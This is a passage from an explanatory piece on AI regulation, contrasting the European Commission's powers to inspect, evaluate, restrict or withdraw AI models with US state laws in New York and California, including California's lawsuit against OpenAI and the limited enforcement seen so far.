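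The EU gives a public authority more power over the decision. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw the model from the European market. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should also include safety margins in their thresholds and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A company that signs the code still makes that judgement first, but the Commission can check it.

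These laws are hard to judge because they have seen little enforcement so far. New York's duties have not begun, and the Commission gained its power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most prominent state case so far, but it relies on older law. California is seeking a penalty per violation far below SB 53's maximum, although the total could be large if the court counts many violations.
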